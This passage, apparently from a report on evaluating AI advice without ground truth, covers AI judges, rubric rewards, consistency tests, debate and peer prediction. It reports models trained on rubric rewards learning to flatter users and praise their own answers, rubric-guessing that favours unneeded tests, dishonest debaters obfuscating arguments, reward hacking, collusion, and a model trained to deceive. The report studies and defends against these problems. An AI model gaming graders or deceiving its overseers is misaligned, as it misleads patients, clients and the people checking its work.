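| **Total (100)** | **37** | **88** | **30** | **90** | **8** | **85** |

The AI judge scored all three scripts well above the pass mark of 50. Its scores for the best and worst scripts differed by only five points, while the committee's differed by 29. Its language scores for the two better scripts were close to the committee's. On the use of law, the central part of the exam, it gave 28 points out of 30 to work that the committee considered worthless. Bielik, a small Polish model, dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding, but the AI judge still gave it 15 points for construction.

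The study used only three scripts and one judge, so it can't show how often this happens, and GPT-4o was already an old model in 2025. But the judge was given the correct analysis, as GPT-5.4 was in the medical test, so lack of an answer key can't explain the failure. The type of criterion may matter as much as the age of the model. A judge can check whether a diagnosis matches "kidney infection" with one comparison, but it needs much of the skill that the exam tests to decide how many of 30 points a judgment deserves for its use of the law.

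Rubric writers can reduce this problem by breaking broad criteria into small ones, such as whether the judgment applies the right deadline for an appeal. But narrow criteria can reject good answers, as some of the software tests did. A lawyer might protect the supplier with a separate insurance requirement and get no credit because the rubric lists only caps.

### When a judge's ranking is stable enough to report

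A panel of AI judges can always produce a ranking, even if the differences in score are meaningless. Chang and colleagues designed ValueBlindBench to decide in advance which claims the scores can support. They tested it on 1,000 trading decisions, 250 from each of four models. For each decision, the model received an hour of cryptocurrency prices, its current holdings and a set of limits on its actions, then chose its trades and explained why. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as how well they handled uncertainty. All three judges were also among the four models being scored.

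Before collecting any scores, the researchers set thresholds for agreement, using a form of kappa that treats a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. If the average kappa across pairs of judges was at least 0.4, they would publish the claim. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they would report only a problem with the method, and below 0.2 they would report no ranking. They also removed each judge in turn to see whether the ranking held, and added 100 explanations that they had written to mislead the judges.

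| Check | Result | Claim it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the overall score | 0.72 | An overall ranking |
| Agreement on awareness of trading limits | 0.20 | No headline claim about this quality |
| Ranking with each judge removed | Claude always first; the others change order without the Claude judge | Claude first, the other three tied |
| 50 long, confident, wrong explanations | Average 1.44, against 4.35 for genuine ones | The judges penalise this kind of error |
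| 50 very short, correct explanations | Average 1.54 | Claude's first place, with a warning about style |

A fourth judge confirmed that the order of the models in second, third and fourth place was not meaningful. It put the Qwen and Gemini models 0.04 points apart, with a margin of error that included zero. An ordinary leaderboard would have reported the overall agreement of 0.72 and ranked the models from first to fourth anyway. With Claude as the only judge, 27 of 36 comparisons between models were statistically significant, but nine of those were not significant for the whole panel.

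The judges' agreement about trading limits was low because the rubric asked whether an explanation considered the limits, which a judge can read in several ways. The researchers rewrote that criterion so that top marks required explicit arithmetic, showing the cash left after the trade and comparing the amount at risk with the permitted maximum. When GPT-5.5 re-marked 120 explanations, the average score fell by 0.42 points and Claude dropped from first place to second on this criterion. The vague wording had favoured models that talked about the limits over those that did the sums. Only one judge used the new wording, so its effect on agreement is unknown.

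Short, correct explanations scored almost as badly as long, wrong ones. Chang and colleagues treat this as their main warning and attribute it to a sharp penalty for explanations under about 60 tokens, which is roughly 60 words in their count. Their data suggest that length is at most part of the reason. Gemini kept 84 per cent of its genuine explanations below that length, yet its average was within 0.03 points of GPT-5.5's and Qwen's. Because the average across all four models was 4.35, most of Gemini's short explanations must have scored well. The planted short explanations probably lacked something else that earned marks, such as a mention of each quality in the rubric. A board that asks for one-page memos would still have reason to worry, because a correct memo could lose marks for leaving out points the board already knows.

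The test used one kind of asset over very short periods. No human panel marked the same explanations, although Chang and colleagues doubt that marks from human investors would have been conclusive. The checks are easy to apply to other advice. For example, a law firm could have three models mark its 100 drafts, remove one model at a time, and add a few drafts that are brief but sound.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

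A rubric score can replace the automatic check that DeepSeek used to train its model on code. The model learns nothing when every attempt at a program fails its tests, whereas a rubric can still separate better answers from worse ones when none is perfect. For example, an AI judge might score four incomplete care plans at 80, 70, 50 and 40 per cent, and training can then favour the first two.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, reported that this training raised scores on HealthBench by up to 31 per cent, compared with training on a single overall rating from an AI judge. The gain is relative, so a score of 30 would rise to about 39. The result shows that the model had learned to meet criteria outside its training material. But HealthBench also uses an AI judge to score answers against criteria, so the result can't show whether patients would receive better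 advice.

A model can raise its score without improving its advice because it has to guess the rubric's criteria. Suppose it is deciding whether to add a thyroid test to a care plan. There is a 20 per cent chance that the rubric awards six points for the test and a 5 per cent chance that it deducts six. Otherwise the rubric doesn't mention it. On average, adding the test earns 0.2 × 6 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.9 points, so training favours adding it, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that the experts did not ask for it. The same arithmetic favours a liability note that lists every conceivable risk and leaves the supplier to work out which three matter.

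Some of these tricks have appeared in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that a model trained with rubric rewards began to open with flattery about the user's question and to add passages praising its own answer. The researchers added criteria that penalised both. This works once someone has noticed the trick, but unnecessary caution is harder to notice than flattery because it resembles good professional practice.

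Keeping the rubric secret gives only partial protection, since a model can learn from the scores alone what judges tend to reward. A developer can limit how long it trains on the scores, as DeepSeek did with helpfulness, and check progress with a different judge and with human experts who have not seen the rubric. If the rubric score keeps rising while the experts' ratings do not, the model is probably learning to raise its score without giving better answers.

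### Thoroughness and the cost of care

AI models tend to recommend more care than physicians. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes a study in NEJM AI in which 20 general-purpose models suggested care plans based on 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits. Other models extracted the orders from these plans and from the physicians' own, and the researchers priced them at the 2026 rates of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people.

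The models' recommendations cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the physicians' average of $97. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Cheng (2026) attributes the difference to diagnostic tests and referrals. Physicians ordered no tests in 66.5 per cent of the cases, and the AI plans added tests in 45 to 79 per cent of those, depending on the model. Routine blood panels were among the most common additions.

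These are calculated prices, not actual bills. Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи*, a Russian popular-science article, adds that the totals exclude the cost of drugs. It also reports that even when the models were given the most frugal instructions, their plans cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians'. Not all the extra care was wasteful. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the AI plans included something that clinical guidelines recommend and the physician had left out. The physicians in the Nigerian clinics had also left out many useful tests.

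A rubric that lists only desirable items would not penalise this excess. Without its sixth criterion, the blood-pressure rubric would give Plan B full marks despite the heart scan. Even with that criterion, a plan with ten unnecessary tests loses the same six points as a plan with one, because the judge can only mark the criterion as met or unmet. Rubric writers could add a separate negative criterion for each test, but they would have to guess which tests a model might include. HealthBench and PRBench both allow negative criteria, so how well they detect over-testing depends on what their writers anticipated.

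Some medical benchmarks directly measure whether a model orders or recommends too much. *GPAgentBench-2K* assigns a price to each diagnostic test, such as $30 for a complete blood count, and uses the total to calculate a penalty. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes a benchmark of 100 cases in which 29 physicians rated thousands of possible actions as helpful or harmful. The benchmark gives separate scores for completeness (whether the model recommends all the highly appropriate actions) and restraint (whether it avoids those of doubtful value). A hospital can then see whether a model got a high completeness score by recommending everything.

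The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reports a study in which models advised against unnecessary care in 94.6 per cent of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6 per cent. They did worse where doctors disagree, recommending needless thyroid scans for 42.8 per cent of patients with small nodules found by chance. The rate of unnecessary test recommendations ranged from under 10 to 80 per cent across chatbots. A hospital therefore can't assume that the 3.2-fold figure applies to the model it uses, and should work out what that model's recommendations would cost on its own cases.

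### Whether higher scores lead to better outcomes

To have criterion validity, a rubric score would have to predict real outcomes, such as heart attacks and strokes for a care plan or the result of a dispute for a liability clause. No published study appears to have tested whether higher-scoring AI advice in law, medicine or strategy leads to better results for the people who follow it. The validation work for HealthBench, PRBench and GDPval compares AI graders with professionals and professionals with one another, without tracking any patients, clients or companies.

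ValueBlindBench did not compare its judges' scores with what the trades earned either, although the researchers could have calculated those earnings from the past prices used in the decisions. Chang and colleagues don't claim to measure investment skill, and they argue that short-term profits are mostly noise. Validity tests taken from economics can expose some faults in a judge without any outcome data, but they can't show that its scores predict outcomes.

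Individual criteria have some indirect support. The SPRINT trial's results can support a criterion that rewards a strict blood-pressure target for suitable patients. A criterion that penalises dangerous doses makes sense because such a dose can harm a patient whatever else the plan contains. The weights and the total score have no comparable support. GPT-5 scored 67 per cent on HealthBench, seven points above OpenAI's earlier model o3, but nobody knows whether that difference would prevent any strokes. It might come from safer prescribing, or from more complete lists of warning signs that patients don't read.

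The Nigerian study is a reason for caution because its academic physicians saw only the text, as an AI judge does. If fuller notes misled those physicians, such notes could also mislead a judge with a rubric, and close agreement between the judge and such readers would not reveal the error.

A hospital group could test the link between rubric scores and outcomes by randomly assigning patients to plans from a high-scoring or a low-scoring model and comparing their health later. Because strokes are rare, the study would need thousands of patients in each group, and it would validate the rubric only for the kinds of patients included. A law firm could instead score old clauses that courts have since ruled on, but most of these would be close cases.

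## Consistency tests, debate and peer comparison

Some tests need neither a rubric nor an answer key. A consistency test compares a model's answers to related questions. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps predict what others will say. All three can run on the day the model gives its advice.

### One lawsuit seen from both sides

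Suppose the supplier's customer loses data and sues, and the supplier asks a model how likely the court is to enforce the £240,000 cap. The model gives a probability of 70 per cent. In a separate conversation, the lawyer asks how likely the court is to refuse to enforce it, and the model gives 45 per cent. If the case reaches judgment, the court must do one or the other, so the two probabilities should sum to 100 per cent, but they sum to 115.

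Even without knowing the right probability, the lawyer can work out that the errors in the two answers add up to at least 15 points, so at least one answer is off by 7.5 points or more. She can't tell which answer is wrong, or whether both are.

She has to ask about two results, exactly one of which must happen. If she asks how likely each side is to "win", the answers need not sum to 100, because the parties may settle or each may win in part.

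### A treatment that changes with an irrelevant detail

Other consistency tests change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the answer stays the same. Suppose a model reads the notes of a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure and recommends a drug in 18 of 20 runs. A researcher adds that the patient prefers morning appointments, and the model now recommends the drug in only 8 of 20. Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A single changed answer might be due to chance, but chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

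It can take expertise to decide that a detail is irrelevant. For example, British guidelines use age and family origin, which may look like background, to choose the first drug for high blood pressure. A changed recommendation is also not an error if both answers are acceptable, as when a model switches between two equally suitable drugs.

### Tests on legal decisions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned such comparisons into a general method. When questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must satisfy a known relation, even if nobody knows those answers. If a model's answers break this relation, at least one of them is wrong.

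GPT-4 gave 175 pairs of forecasts, each with the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 100 per cent, but in 10.9 per cent of the pairs the sum was off by more than 20 points, compared with 52.6 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. Randomness in the answers explained little of this. In a related test that reworded the questions, it accounted for less than a fifth of the large contradictions.

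One test on legal decisions used a small language model trained to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact without changing its meaning seldom changed the prediction, so a tester who tried only random rewordings would have thought the model reliable. But rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight flipped half of the predictions of "no violation" and 7 per cent of the predictions of a violation.

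They also had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. For each suspect, they made ten altered records that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. In one of these cases, the worse record included an additional crime. The test doesn't require knowing how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. The models are long out of date, but the method works on any model.

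### Putting a price on a contradiction

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. If the supplier's model bought bets at its own probabilities, it would pay 70p for a bet that returns £1 if the court enforces the cap, and 45p for one that returns £1 if the court refuses. It would spend £1.15 and get back £1 whatever the court decided, giving the seller a riskless profit of 15p, known as *arbitrage*.

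The researchers use a market in which prices move as people trade. For an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Here p is the stated probability that the event happens, q is the stated probability that it does not, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is 0 if p and q sum to 1, and about 0.024 if p is 0.70 and q is 0.45. The researchers count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the value for 0.5 and 0.6. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a sum of 1 by the same 0.1, but give a V of about 0.057. The measure is stricter in this case because the two answers put the chance that the event does not happen at 11 and 1 per cent, a large difference to anyone buying insurance.

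Paleka and colleagues then tested whether more consistent models are also more accurate. They used forecasters built on eight models from 2024, ten kinds of consistency check, and questions whose answers became known that summer. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, a standard way to score errors in probability forecasts. In the table, 1 would mean that consistency and accuracy rise exactly in step, and 0 that they are unrelated. For comparison, the last row shows how closely the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tracked their forecasting errors.

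| Check | Example | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | Enforcing and refusing sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | Chance of a lawsuit × chance of refusal if there is one = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general exam | | 0.55 | 0.38 |

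Asking about the lawsuit from both sides can therefore prove an error, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. The conditional check is a much better guide. If a model estimates a 20 per cent chance that the customer sues, and a 30 per cent chance that the court refuses the cap if the customer does, it should estimate a 6 per cent chance of both.

All ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Their questions also resolved within months, so the result may not hold for a forecast about a Polish subsidiary's eighth year. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will allow a longer test.

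Making a model more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted its forecasts until they were more consistent with one another. It passed more of the checks it had adjusted for, but did not reliably improve in accuracy or on other checks. Fluri and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite. The rate of large contradictions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent on such pairs, but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on reworded questions. Training a model to pass consistency tests may therefore make those tests useless as a sign of accuracy.

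### Lessons from surveys about clean rivers

Some advice has no right answer because it depends on how much people value different things. Economists face this problem in *stated-preference* surveys, which ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner rivers. They therefore test whether the answers change when something relevant changes and stay the same otherwise. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied the same tests to six AI models.

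Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for cleaner water in return for a yearly tax lasting five years. The researchers varied the tax from $20 to $3,000, along with the improvement, the region and the household's income, and collected 16,200 votes. Support should fall as the tax rises. Cleaning a large region should also be worth at least as much as cleaning only the household's own river basin, which lies inside it. A person who breaks these rules may just have unusual preferences, but it is a mistake to advise a household to pay less for the larger cleanup than for the smaller one it includes.

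| Models | Effect of a higher tax, at an income of $75,000 | Large region worth at least as much as the part |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini | Little or none; 100% and 87% of votes still yes at $3,000 | Mostly impossible to test |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o | Clear for a distant river basin, very weak for the household's own | Failed 5 of 8 comparisons |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra | Clear; 0% and 8% of votes yes at $3,000 | Passed every comparison |

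The two newest models, Sonnet 5 and Terra, passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score. But Sonnet 5 valued the policies at about four times what people in the original survey did, and Terra at about six times. Neither the models' values nor the survey's can be treated as the correct answer, so the gap doesn't show which values are wrong.

Haiku's answers also depended on the form of the question. It had voted for a $3,000 tax every time, but when the researchers asked for the highest tax worth paying, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. A board could use the same test by asking a model for the highest price worth paying for a Polish competitor and, separately, whether to buy at various prices. If the model recommends buying above its own maximum, at least one of its answers is wrong.

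The survey always listed No before Yes, so a habit of choosing the last option might explain some of the flat results. Alexander and Kling plan to repeat the survey with the order reversed.

### Why passing proves little

A contradiction between two answers proves that at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong. Suppose the court has a 40 per cent chance of enforcing the cap. A model could put the chance of enforcement at 70 per cent and the chance of non-enforcement at 30 per cent, which is consistent but off by 30 points. A model that answers 50 per cent to every question passes both the test with opposite questions and the test with rewordings, without using any legal information. Alexander and Kling warn that a model could pass their tests by recommending a fixed share of income.

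Many different checks make such tricks harder. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model needs a coherent picture of the world to pass them all, but that picture can still be wrong.

A failed consistency test does not show that a person would do better, either. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board should not affect the program's estimate of a player's chances, but in rare cases it changed the estimate by up to 69 percentage points. A hospital that finds an occasional contradiction in an AI's care plans has an error to correct, but it would have to ask its physicians the same questions to learn whether they are more consistent.

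### How a debate works

A consistency test can show that an error exists without showing where it is. Debate rewards another model for finding it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which one wins. A client can base a decision on the verdict, and a developer can use it as a training reward.

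Suppose one model argues that a court would enforce the supplier's liability cap because the customer could have insured its own data. Its opponent replies that small businesses can't buy that insurance. The first model names a policy, and the opponent says it excludes losses caused by a software supplier. The judge can now settle the disputed point by reading the policy's exclusions, without knowing how courts assess a cap.

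The hope behind debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, since a liar has to protect every part of the story and the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and his co-authors proved that, under idealised conditions, debate lets a judge of limited ability reach the right answer to problems far too hard for the judge alone.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can defeat this method by splitting an easy question into hard ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly determine that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors in any reasonable time. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.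 The opponent knows at least one claim is false but can't say which. This *obfuscated arguments* problem also appeared in earlier experiments. An error in a sales forecast built on 200 small assumptions could be hard to locate for the same reason.

In the proposed solution, one model, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and labels the estimator's probability too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller claims until they reach a question that a human can answer. If the prover finds a real error in the probabilities, it receives a reward proportional to the size of the error.

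Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is only 10 points too low. If the prover uses the same trick at the next level, the estimate is only about one point too low. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the error.

The method has a cost, because it also rejects correct arguments that a small error could overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an argument to satisfy

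chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest chance of error in any one claim and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 per cent chance. A case for entering Poland that needs ten separate assumptions to hold has a ρ of 10, so the same 5 per cent could make its conclusion wrong up to half the time.

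These results are mathematical proofs about idealised debaters. An earlier version contained an error in the main theorem, which the researchers corrected by redefining stability. The proofs also assume that a human can answer the last, narrow question. That assumption holds when the question is about an insurance policy the judge can read today, but not when it is about the Polish subsidiary's sales in its eighth year, which nobody can look up yet.

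### Experiments with human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Some judges gave an answer, read a debate with three short turns per side, and answered again. Others questioned a single model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer, a setup called *consultancy*.

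*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar experiment closer to medicine, in which people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure.

| Judges and questions | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, science and technology | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
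| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 84.8 → 90.4 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85.3 → 78.9 | 84.4 → 76.6 |

In both experiments, judges were more accurate after a debate than in their first answers. Some of the gain might come from thinking again, although the consultancy groups also had a second chance and did slightly worse. In the first experiment, judges were still only a little more accurate after a debate than a coin toss. Confident judges were right more often. Across the debates, 61.3 per cent of judgments were correct, rising to 74 per cent among those in which the judge reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a vote that gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves brought no further gain.

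Among AI judges, the gain for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant, but the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 after debate was not. Discussion among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 led to conformity. Judges in the minority changed their answer in 25.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.2 per cent for those in the majority, and they were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A hospital that wants several AI opinions on a care plan should therefore use different models, or count their votes before they see one another's reasoning.

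Developers have also built debate systems for professional work. In *BLUEmed* (2026), two models look for errors in a clinical note, each using a different medical reference source, and argue for up to two rounds. A third model decides from their arguments and references without seeing the note, so it is unlikely to catch an error that neither of them mentions. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentsCourt, which stages arguments for a plaintiff and a defendant before a model reaches a legal decision. The survey also compares several AI judges that use such active checking and finds that the gains were uneven.

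In earlier experiments, debate was most useful when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. A client who has never read the court rulings on liability caps is in the same position as that judge. A debate may bring out the important passages, but the debaters can quote only rulings that courts have already made.

### Debate compared with asking a good model

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using AI usually review a single model's answer, and a good model is right far more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared simple methods of helping people judge AI answers with letting them consult a capable model freely, and found that the simple methods had no overall advantage. The paper reports no known published test with human judges in which any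 such method beat a leading model that could argue for the answer it chose.

Carro and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly about 85 per cent of the time before any debate, while people reached 57.6 per cent on the same topics after one. A supplier who wanted only the most accurate answer would therefore do better to copy either model's answers. Supporters of debate can reply that it is meant to catch a mistaken or dishonest model, which copying the model's answers can never do. Debate is therefore most valuable where the client has little other reason to trust the model.

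A single critique may give most of the benefit of debate with less computation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it was right, and a weaker model judged. In three of five combinations of models, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often when they heard a critic as well as the proposer. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

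The critic did not help in the other two combinations, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat its objections instead of checking them. Before relying on an AI critic, a law firm can test for both problems by planting errors in old drafts, comparing how many the critic and the reviewing lawyer each find, and seeing whether the lawyer looks up the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues have not tested the method in fields without automatic checks, and the lawyer could not look up a claim that a court would find the cap unreasonable.

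Debate may also make training rewards harder to exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate training with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Carro and colleagues describe its result as the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking, but they also cite a study in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

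Peer prediction needs no judge to decide who is right. It rewards a respondent if the answer helps to predict what another respondent will say, on the theory that people who honestly report on the same facts give related answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the name in 2005. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the idea to language models. A third model, called the expert, predicts model B's answer before and after seeing model A's, and A's payoff is

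ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

Suppose both models assess many clauses like the supplier's. Each predicts enforcement for half of them, and the two models agree 80 per cent of the time. Before seeing A's answer, the expert puts the chance that B will predict refusal at 50 per cent. If A predicts refusal, the expert raises that chance to 80 per cent. A's score is then ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47, if B agrees, and ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or −0.92, if B disagrees.

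| What A does, if B is honest | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its real conclusion | 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Reports the opposite | 0.2 × 0.47 − 0.8 × 0.92 | −0.64 |
| Gives an answer that tells the expert nothing | No change in the prediction | 0 |

Honesty is A's best strategy as long as B is honest too. The basic proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Qiu and colleagues show that a large, varied group of respondents and experts can partly replace this assumption.

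They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including law and medicine. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size, to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer prediction scores as the reward, without using the correct answers. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. AI judges did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over a hundredfold. These models were small by current standards, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them deceptive.

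### Surprisingly common answers and forecasts of forecasts

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks respondents for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is a type of average of everyone's predictions, and respondents earn further points for predicting the shares well. Suppose 40 of 100 lawyers say that a court would refuse to enforce the supplier's cap, but the group predicted that only 20 would. That answer scores ln(40 ÷ 20), or 0.69, while the majority's answer scores ln(60 ÷ 80), or −0.29. This can happen if some of the lawyers know the *St Albans* case, in which the courts refused to enforce a similar cap, and expect most of their colleagues to overlook it. The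 method can therefore favour an informed minority that would lose a simple vote.

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters for being close to the median forecast of a separate group that answers the same question. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for questions that nobody can resolve in time. If a board asks two groups how likely the Polish subsidiary is to be profitable by its eighth year, and the second group's median is 40 per cent, a member of the first group who said 45 scores better than one who said 70. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed does best by trying to be accurate, because the other group's median will probably be accurate too. But if everyone has read the same optimistic market report, forecasters can score well by repeating it.

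### When everyone makes the same mistake

None of these scores depends on what a court eventually decides. Suppose models A and B both learned a mistaken rule about liability caps and usually reach the wrong conclusion. If they agree 80 per cent of the time, each still scores 0.19 on average. The Bayesian truth serum can reward an informed minority of lawyers who know the *St Albans* case, but only if such a minority exists.

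Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if their errors have a common source. If three models each misjudge 20 per cent of clauses independently, all three will be wrong on 0.8 per cent of clauses, but this rises to 20 per cent if they all misjudge the same ones. For models that learned from much of the same text, the rate could be anywhere in between. Models might also collude, a problem for which Qiu and colleagues offer only initial results.

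Peer scoring is therefore better at detecting lies and empty answers than honest mistakes. A law firm can make shared mistakes less likely by giving its respondents different evidence, such as court judgments for one model and insurance data for another, and by including a lawyer who has litigated similar clauses.

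## Quick tasks and simulations as evidence about slow tasks

None of the methods so far can tell a board whether its Polish subsidiary will make money. The board may trust the AI's memo anyway, because the same model has solved hard problems in mathematics and code, where the answers could be checked. This inference rests on three premises:

1. Writing a good memo takes the same abilities as solving those problems.
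2. Training rewarded good memos as reliably as it rewarded correct code.
3. The model works as hard when nobody can check the result as when somebody can.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. A model might reason well but lack information about Polish employers, or it might have learned to write memos that graders like. It might also be able to do the work but skip the difficult parts. An employer who hires a mathematics graduate as a strategy analyst makes a similar inference, but has usually seen how earlier graduates turned out.

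### Gains outside mathematics and code

Researchers can test whether skill carries over by training a model on one kind of task and measuring its scores on others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) did this with models trained on mathematics, testing them on planning, science, conversation and following instructions. Only some of the models improved on the other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used, consistently carried over more of their gains than models trained to imitate worked solutions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) still called the size of the effect "actively debated".

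*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training questions and the type of reward separately. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved results in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with automatic checks. This supports the premise that checkable and open-ended work draw on shared abilities. But the board needs skill to transfer from checkable work to open-ended work, and the study found that transfer differed by direction. It recommends training on open-ended requests as an efficient way to improve at both. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and other models judged the open-ended answers.

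Developers can also create checkable questions within law and medicine. In *Knowledge-to-Verification*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract linked facts from legal, medical and agricultural texts. For example, it might extract that apixaban helps prevent strokes and that an irregular heartbeat makes strokes more likely. The system hides one item, such as "apixaban", and turns the rest into a fill-in-the-blank question. A program can then check the answer against the hidden word.

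An AI judge also marks the model's reasoning against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The reward is

R = F + A + cp

where F is up to 0.75 points for following the required format, A is 6 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of criteria that the reasoning meets. The value of c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer whose reasoning meets 80 per cent of the criteria can therefore earn 7.55 points, while persuasive reasoning that leads to a wrong answer earns at most 0.75.

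The table compares the developer's standard version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with a version that Yuan and colleagues trained from the same starting point.

| Test scores (%) | Standard version | Trained on fill-in-the-blank questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 69.1 | 78.1 |
| Medicine | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Law | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| School mathematics | 91.5 | 88.7 |

The gain in law was small and came mostly from multiple-choice exams. The score on LawBench, a collection of legal tasks, rose only from 54.8 to 55.2. The gains came from training on legal and medical material, so they aren't evidence that skill at code carries over to those fields. Knowing more law would help a model draft the supplier's liability cap, but no hidden word in a text can settle whether a court will enforce it.

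### Progress that stays hidden until the work is usable

People who think that skill does carry over argue that the carryover is hard to see because users tend to judge a memo by whether they can use it, and a usable memo has to get many things right at once. Suppose a memo has ten essential parts, and the model gets each part right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance that each part is right | Chance that all ten are right |
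|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

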